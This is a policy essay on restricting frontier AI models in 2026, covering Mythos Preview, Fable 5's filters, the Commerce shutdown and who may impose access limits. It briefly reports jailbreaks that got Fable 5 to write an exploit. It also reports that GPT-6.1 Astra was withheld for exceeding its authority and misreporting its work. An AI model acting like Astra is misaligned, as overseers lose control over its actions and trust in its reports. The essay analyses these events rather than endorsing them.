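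Fort replied in a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that the fair comparison was Aisle's real record, not its experiments with tiny models. By April the company had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that experts with a well-built system didn't need Mythos Preview to find flaws, and expert attackers may not need it either. But it tells us little about attackers who lack such a system, whom a restriction is most likely to hold back.

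The model's results also varied between programs. It found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that many other AI tools had already scanned. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, a much larger program.

### False alarms and missing figures

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, complained that Anthropic's announcement gave no false-positive rates. Without them, nobody could tell whether the flaws it showcased were typical of the model's output or picked from many mistaken reports. Schneier and Lie made the same objection, comparing the announcement to a highlight reel, and asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

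Anthropic later answered part of this with a running count of its models' findings in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as real, according to the count (Anthropic, 2026). It covers all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

The figure is encouraging, but it makes the results look better than they are. The firms had reviewed only about 17% of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic gives them the most serious ones first. Findings also count as real if someone had already reported them or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix them. If only half of the unreviewed candidates turned out to be real, the overall rate would be about 57%.

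The model was less reliable at rating severity. In April, Anthropic reported that reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time in a small sample. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie were right that the first figures were not enough to judge by.

None of these numbers measures how many flaws the model misses or how often it flags sound code. To measure either, outsiders would need to run the model on code whose flaws they already knew, which only organisations with access can do.

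Anthropic uses a public ledger to make its reports of flaws easier to check. It first publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but anyone who has them can recompute it. Anthropic publishes the details once the maintainer has had time to fix the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that it hasn't changed the finding in the meantime.

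The security company VulnCheck found that the ledger listed 27 repaired flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. VulnCheck also found that the showcase FreeBSD flaw was missing. The November version includes that flaw and corrects an overcount. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell that month after the company discovered that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

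### Few repairs so far

The first group of partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within weeks. Anthropic has not published how many of these the partners have fixed. The open-source figures are more detailed, and Coopersmith (2026) posted some of them to a security mailing list in May under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

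| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 still open, even if Anthropic reported no more.

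The pace of repairs bears directly on the premise that delay gives defenders time. A pessimistic estimate is that maintainers repair half of the remaining flaws every 180 days. At that rate, by 2 November they would have fixed 47% of the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, only 39% would have been fixed. The real share may be higher, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and some of the reports were duplicates or false alarms. But repairs were probably still slower than the pessimistic estimate.

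Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for part of this, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. It also admitted that the model was adding to the load on already overwhelmed maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

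Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had already patched.

Companies that repair their own code do much better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security product, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the bigger difference is that a company can tell its own programmers to fix something, while an open-source project often depends on volunteers. A few months' head start therefore helped Firefox a lot, and probably helped much less for a small library that thousands of other programs use.

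A patch protects only the people who install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. A hospital that takes a month to install updates would be exposed for almost all of that month.

### Choosing the defenders

Schneier and Lie also objected to one private company deciding which infrastructure gets protected first. They thought it sensible to start with the makers of the most widely used software, but pointed out that AI models are weakest on unusual code, such as the software in medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks. They wanted engineers and academics who know those systems to have access as well.

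Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and the addition of sectors such as water, power and healthcare. This partly answered the objection. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools, so the programme still reached roughly one in a thousand of them.

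OpenAI gave access to far more people. In February it had started a scheme to verify security workers' identities, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse defensive security work less often, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It soon extended restricted access to biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research offered to vetted organisations.

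A larger group is harder to guard. If each member has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 18% with 200 members and 86% with 2,000. Outsiders got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview even though the group was small. Since Anthropic hosts the model, it can cut off intruders, which Meta could not do after the LLaMA leak.

Neither company has published evidence that it admitted the right number of members. It would help to compare the flaws each new batch of members repaired with the misuse detected in that batch, and both companies probably have the records to do so.

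### Fable 5 and its filters

On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Seven days later, it put such a model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making filters both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it gave up some precision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests because the company had tuned them conservatively to release the model quickly.

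VKTR reported that when a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This happens with some questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The fallback is a clever compromise because a student whose harmless biology question triggers the filter loses only the difference in quality between the two models, while an attacker gets only help that was already commercially available.

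Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure doesn't show how much more they affected some users than others. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the filters triggered in every one of them, the average would still be under 5%, but a small security firm would have little reason to pay for the new model. The firm could apply for Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening it more widely. A figure for security and biology sessions alone would be a much better measure of how the filters affected people working in those fields.

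Anthropic also made Fable 5 less helpful with some AI development work, without telling users when it was doing so. It reversed this within days.

Secrecy does make a limit harder to work around, because people don't know where it lies. But a researcher who unknowingly gets worse help may conclude that a good idea has failed, whereas a notice would let them switch to another tool. Hidden limits also make outside tests less reliable, because an evaluator can't tell whether the model is unable to do a task or has been deliberately weakened. Anthropic could have limited the same requests openly, as it did for biology.

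### Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI split GPT-6 Astra into public and vetted access when it released the model in September. The public version helped with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the advanced functions, though OpenAI expected to add more partners through Daybreak.

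Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky.

Account-level limits matter because refusals alone are not enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who tries ten different prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. A system that detects nine failed attempts can close the account before the tenth.

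Since October, the developers have offered vetted users more kinds of access while keeping the limits on everyone else. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two application programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The security programme also covers versions of cheaper models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, with advanced cyber abilities. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview, so a small organisation that passes the vetting can afford about three times as much use.

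The strongest public models have overtaken restricted ones. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on. Protection now depends mostly on filters and account checks, as it does for Astra, and much less on withholding a particular model from the public.

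Downloadable models have no such outer layer. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Kimi K3's weights became public less than four months after the Mythos announcement, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used the model to find new flaws in real software. These discoveries suggest that the head start in finding flaws was short, though they don't show that Kimi K3 can write exploits as well as Mythos Preview could.

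### What Anthropic knew and what it presumed

If Ruth and Daniel's board had voted in April on releasing Mythos Preview to everyone without filters, the proposal would have been easy to reject. The model wrote working attacks far more often than any model on sale, and maintainers had barely begun to fix the vulnerabilities it had found. Even Daniel could reasonably have put the chance of net harm above 50% and voted with Ruth.

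Ruth and Daniel would have disagreed about a release with crude filters, like the one in June. Anthropic published no test showing that such filters would have failed in April. It may have needed the nine weeks to build them, which would justify the delay, but it didn't publish enough for an outsider to tell. Ruth would have presumed the filters were inadequate until somebody tested them, and Daniel would have asked for the test. A published record of how often attackers broke early versions of the filters would have helped both.

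Anthropic also had to assume that a head start would lead to repairs. That was sensible in April, because the only way to find out was to try. The results since then support giving early access to organisations that can fix their own software, and they support Anthropic spending more to help volunteers write patches. They do not support holding a model back for longer in the hope that open-source maintainers will catch up, because at the current pace the maintainers are falling further behind every week.

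The hidden limits on AI development had the weakest evidence behind them. Anthropic had demonstrated what Mythos Preview could do to a browser, but it offered no comparable evidence that ordinary help with AI research was dangerous enough to justify secretly weakening that help.

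## Who may impose the restriction

Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the US government overruled the company's plans for its next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days.

Whether a model should stay restricted is a separate question from who has the authority to restrict it. Ruth could think the June shutdown was prudent and still hold that the officials behind it had no authority to order it. Daniel could accept their authority even if he thought the shutdown was foolish.

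### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Federal agencies would see "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* reported that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order did not require a licence or clearance. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

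Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, before that framework existed. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

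Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reported that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

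The reason was a reported jailbreak. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing, had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted access to the model restored.

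On launch day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute posted that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are compatible because strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but Commerce still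 had a lot to explain.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

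To get there, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new guardrails as part of an agreement with the government and adds that some users soon complained about blocked questions on basic biology.

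### Two claims to caution

Commerce could defend the directive with Ruth's reasoning. It had a report of a hole in the safeguards, didn't know how large the hole was, and could reverse its order at any time. If a foreign intelligence service was already using the bypass, each day of delay would have helped that service.

Anthropic could also claim to be cautious. Before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards and set the filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin. A jailbreak that bypasses only these refusals unlocks nothing dangerous. The company also worried about the harm from restriction, saying that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing frontier models.

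Both sides feared serious cyberattacks, but they disagreed about how much evidence each remedy should require. Commerce acted on a possible bypass, while Anthropic wanted evidence that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

The directive does poorly on Steel's two tests. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were looking for flaws in critical software, so a rule against leaving such software exposed would have been a reason to reject the directive as well as to issue it. A less disruptive remedy was probably available too. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build and agree on the new classifier, but it could have sent all security requests to an older model in the meantime. The government's case is helped by a Politico report, cited by Bove, that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials may have concluded that only an order would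 work, though that doesn't explain why the order had to be so broad.

Commerce could have been right to order the shutdown on Friday and wrong to continue it on Monday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown does 2 units of harm a day through lost use, while leaving the model on does 30 units a day if the bypass is dangerous. The shutdown is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2/30, or about 7%. An official who puts that chance at 15% on Friday evening should order it. If weekend tests show that many older models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 2%, the expected harm from leaving the model on is only 0.6 units a day. Each further day offline then does 1.4 units more harm than good.

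### The missing statute

Commerce cited a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is an export, because the customer never receives the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that three opinions the department issued between 2009 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside the export rules. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under those rules, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked the power to restrict it.

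Commerce's best reply is probably that access might give away the technology through distillation, if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

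The same essay notes that the export rules exempt software that has already spread widely. This kind of authority is therefore weakest where a mistake is hardest to reverse. The Commerce Department could shut down a hosted, filtered model in an evening, but it has no similar power over a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Anthropic obeyed the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In June, such a process would have required a law defining the danger and naming the official who could act on it. The official would have had to give Anthropic written evidence, including a comparison with other models, and hear its response before the order took effect, or soon afterwards in an emergency. A court could then have reviewed the decision.

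By November, Anthropic had drafted its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the government could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

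The Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, would almost certainly have failed that test. Anthropic applies something like Ruth's rule to its own releases but asks the state to follow Daniel's, since the bill puts the burden of proof on the government. These positions are consistent if one thinks officials are more likely to abuse a power to stop releases than a company is to abuse its freedom to make them. But Anthropic would benefit from a high bar, and a near-term risk to more than 50 people is hard to prove before the first attack, especially for pathogens.

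The fear of abuse had some basis. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the June directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He noted that Amodei had that same month supported giving the government power to block dangerous models after a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. This does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but Commerce could have eased that suspicion by publishing its reasons.

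### Developer, government or independent body

Three kinds of decider could hold the power to restrict a model, and each is strong where another is weak.

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the model and its users best | Has intelligence about attackers, but needs access to the model | Sees what the developer or the law lets it see |
| Incentives | Revenue, reputation, an edge over rivals | Fear of blame for an attack, political grudges and favours | Income from the firms it examines, or from the state |
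| Accountability | Customers and investors, and courts after harm | Elections, legislators and courts, if it publishes its orders | Whoever appoints and pays it |
| Speed | Hours | A day by letter, years by statute | Probably weeks |

The strongest argument for public authority is accountability. People whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack never agreed to the release of the AI model used in it, and they can't vote out the developer's chief executive. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to his office. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues for mandatory reviews of models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and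 security clearances to replace the government.

In June, the government made little use of this advantage. Kessler said that an is-informed letter, unlike an ordinary export licence, doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Voters can't hold anyone responsible for an order without knowing what it says and why it was issued. According to Capitol Releases' *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, members of both parties had to write to Commerce to ask for its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for restoring access.

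An independent body could stand between a company that wants to sell and officials who want to avoid blame, but keeping it independent is difficult. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose the next contract. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

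That document also criticises a proposal that would require CAISI to test each model before release but would not let it block the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish the tests in time. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act similarly gives the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and permits deployment if the government misses the deadline.

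Suppose the NSA has two review teams that each need 30 days per model, and five developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two reviews by day 30 and four by day 60, so the fifth developer can release its model unexamined when the review deadline passes. If the law instead kept a model off the market until its review ended, an understaffed agency could block it indefinitely without giving a reason. A deadline is therefore a default, because it determines who loses when the evidence is incomplete. Letting developers release models after the deadline follows openness by default, while requiring a finished review follows the precautionary stance, whatever the rest of the law says.

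Under the most sensible arrangement, the developer would supply the model and its records, an independent tester with a legal right of access would examine them, and a public official would decide whether to impose the restriction, subject to court review. In an emergency, the official could act first, provided the other steps followed within days.

### Restriction as a source of power

Some critics object to all three deciders because whoever controls access gains power over everyone who needs it. The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, published *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) while Fable 5 was still offline. It argues that gated releases and export controls concentrate that power in a few companies and US agencies. Officials could use safety measures to discipline firms that displease them, and countries whose access Washington cut off overnight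 might turn to Chinese models.

The Stimson Center would put the effort into resilience instead. Its strongest evidence is that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect hospitals and power grids. That is a fair criticism of the government's priorities but a weak argument against restriction, because Anthropic pays for its own filters with money that would not otherwise go to the agency. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos and objects mainly to making such restrictions permanent.

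Other critics of Project Glasswing think selective access shifts power irreversibly. They argue that after ChatGPT launched in 2022, anyone with a few dollars could use the strongest model available, but that as models become more dangerous, developers have more reason to keep the strongest ones for themselves and chosen partners. This widens the gap between insiders and the public, and the insiders can use their advantage to gain more, for example by running AI-powered companies in one industry after another. In their view, democracy has depended on governments needing ordinary people as workers and soldiers, and if AI removes that need, the public may have no way to take the power back.

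This is a precautionary argument against restriction. Like Ruth's argument against publishing weights, it is based on the risk of taking a step that nobody can undo. Its first premise is oversimplified, because developers had stronger models in-house well before Mythos. The evidence since April is mixed. The public Opus 5.5 has overtaken the restricted Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep much stronger models unreleased.

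The weakest step in the argument is from a temporary lead to a permanent one. A government can still order a company to share access, tax its profits or break it up, and it is easier to supervise five companies than millions of users. The argument is much stronger if the government itself has privileged access and does not want to extend it to others. That possibility is a good reason to insist that nobody can restrict a model indefinitely without justifying the restriction again.

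### Published access procedures

Before any of these disputes, Kembery and Reed's *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024) criticized developers for making access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed proposed that each company publish a Responsible Access Policy.

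The company would first test what a model can do under each kind of access. The public might use the model through a chat window, while approved researchers fine-tune it and a government institute holds the full weights. Someone who can fine-tune the model may get abilities out of it that a chat user can't, so a single risk rating would be misleading. The company would then estimate the skill, time and resources of each group of users, and set out the results in a grid of groups against kinds of access. Finally, it would commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each kind of access. If the evidence was unclear, it could give a group a trial period on a closely monitored service.

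Kembery and Reed admit that a policy a company publishes but doesn't carry out could do harm by making legislation seem unnecessary. Their proposal calls for continuing review but provides no right of appeal for rejected applicants and no automatic end to restrictions. A fair procedure, whether a company or a government runs it, needs both an appeal and an automatic end date, as well as criteria and evidence.

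Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is a useful start on the criteria. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would at least have made clear what Commerce and Anthropic were disagreeing about. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI models, so a government should not adopt it unchanged.

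Officials should put their evidence in writing and show it to the developer. If they rely on secret intelligence, an independent tester with a security clearance could check it, and the public could get a summary. Commerce could have published the finding that a bypass existed without explaining how to use it.

Users need a way to appeal as much as developers do, and the appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. In June, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada went to court to challenge the directive. A small hospital that Anthropic turns down for Mythos 5 has no such option, because no law entitles it to the model.

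Automatic expiry limits how long a mistaken emergency order stays in force. An emergency restriction on a hosted model could lapse after 14 days unless the decider showed fresh evidence for renewing it, which should not be difficult if the danger was real. Restrictions on publishing model weights should not expire this way. If one lapsed because an official forgot to renew it and the weights were published, nobody could undo the release, so publication should always require an explicit decision to allow it.

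### Legal powers in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in putting such a power into law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it in the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

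American law offers less authority to impose restrictions. Illinois has passed a frontier safety bill that relies on audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares this bill and several other measures with federal proposals. An audit can expose weak safeguards, but an auditor can't stop a release without legal authority. In September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. The accord is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) noted on 4 December, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

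The review process under the June order is voluntary as well, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part. Companies may also have trouble finding out what the process involves. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported before the November elections that the White House had shared an outline of the framework with a handful of technology companies but had not published the specifics. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

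| Measure | Status | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, once the model is on the market |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force | Nobody under the order itself |
| White House accord | Signed in September | Nobody except the developer |
| Senate draft | Reported in September | The federal government |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November | The government, after an NSA review, unless it misses the deadline |
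| Anthropic's draft bill | Shared privately with Congress | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The override raises the question of whether Washington or the states should have authority over AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier House proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict.

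Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory safety rules for frontier developers. It describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, is president.

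## Whether withholding access proves earlier critics right

When a company withholds a model, people who disagree about AI often take the decision as proof that their own side was right. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision and argued that it showed why governments should make such decisions instead. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, drew nearly the opposite lesson: OpenAI had tested the model, refused to clear it and abandoned the release, all without a law requiring it to.

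Some earlier critics warned that AI systems would become dangerous, some warned that a few firms would decide who may use them, and others said that talk of danger was marketing. All of them could be partly right, since a company can withhold a dangerous model, gain power by doing so and benefit from the publicity. But the decision to withhold a model is, by itself, weaker evidence for each claim than these critics tend to think.

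### How much one decision can show

Suppose, using invented figures, that companies build 200 powerful models, 100 of which are dangerous, meaning their release would do serious harm that existing models could not. A company withholds a dangerous model 60% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time, because it sometimes misjudges a model, fears a scandal or wants attention.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
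|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Released | 40 | 70 | 36% |

Someone who thought a model equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and then learned that the company had withheld it, should raise their estimate of the chance of danger from one half to two thirds. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that the model is harmless.

People who start with different estimates of the danger will still disagree after a developer withholds access. A sceptic who gave danger a 10% chance should move to 18%, and a worrier who gave it 90% should move to 95%. That may be why such decisions convert so few people. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It also included the views of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and President Trump, who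 has called such worries a hoax.

A second company's restriction adds less evidence of danger than it seems to. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a source familiar with the model who thought it roughly as capable as Mythos. The odds that models of this kind are dangerous would double again, to 4 to 1, if OpenAI had judged the danger entirely for itself, but would stay at 2 to 1 if it restricted its model only because vetting had become respectable. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, since OpenAI had begun vetting security workers in February, before Anthropic's restriction.

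An outside test would provide much stronger evidence. Suppose that independent testers, using their own methods, confirm the danger in 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly report it in 5% of the harmless ones. Among the 90 withheld models, they would report danger in 48 dangerous ones and about 1.5 harmless ones. A positive result would therefore raise the odds that a model is dangerous sixteenfold, to 32 to 1. Testers who only repeated the company's own experiment would add less evidence, because a flaw in the experiment could affect both results.

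### Warnings that came true

In *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, Katherine Forrest, a lawyer and former federal judge, wrote that people who had dismissed AI as hype were wrong, and that the arrival of a model too powerful for public release was "itself a sufficient reason" to say so. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman reacted similarly, calling Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign".

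The unstated premise is that a company gives up sales only if it has seen something alarming. Even if that is true, withholding access shows only that the company believes its model is dangerous. Forrest would presumably accept that a company can sincerely but wrongly believe its model is safe, and Anthropic could likewise have been sincere and mistaken about the danger. The evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous is that it wrote working exploits far more often than earlier models did, and that evidence would have been just as strong if Anthropic had put the model on sale.

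The inference also tends to treat every earlier warning as confirmed at once. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discussed systems that search software for vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview is a good reason to give its contributors credit. It is a much weaker reason to believe someone who predicted engineered pandemics or human extinction. GPT-6.1 Astra had different faults. OpenAI withheld it because it exceeded its authority and misreported its work. According to CBS News, OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between a model that oversteps and a lazy one that gives up when it meets an obstacle. Astra's faults support people who warned that AI agents would exceed their instructions, but they are almost no evidence of whether criminals could use the model to rob a bank.

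In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) is more careful about who was right and about what. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and was dismayed that attendees were talking about AI instead of global poverty. He now says he was plainly wrong. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for AI if it mattered so much, and he overrated how well such institutions predict the future.

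Matthews's concession is limited, however. He credits the people he met with being open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and could transform society, and he notes that they disagreed among themselves about the dangers. A reader replied that they could be right about all that and still have done little to make AI safer. Matthews also changed his mind because of eleven years of progress that anyone could observe, which is a much better reason than one company's decision about one product.

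### The charge of crying wolf

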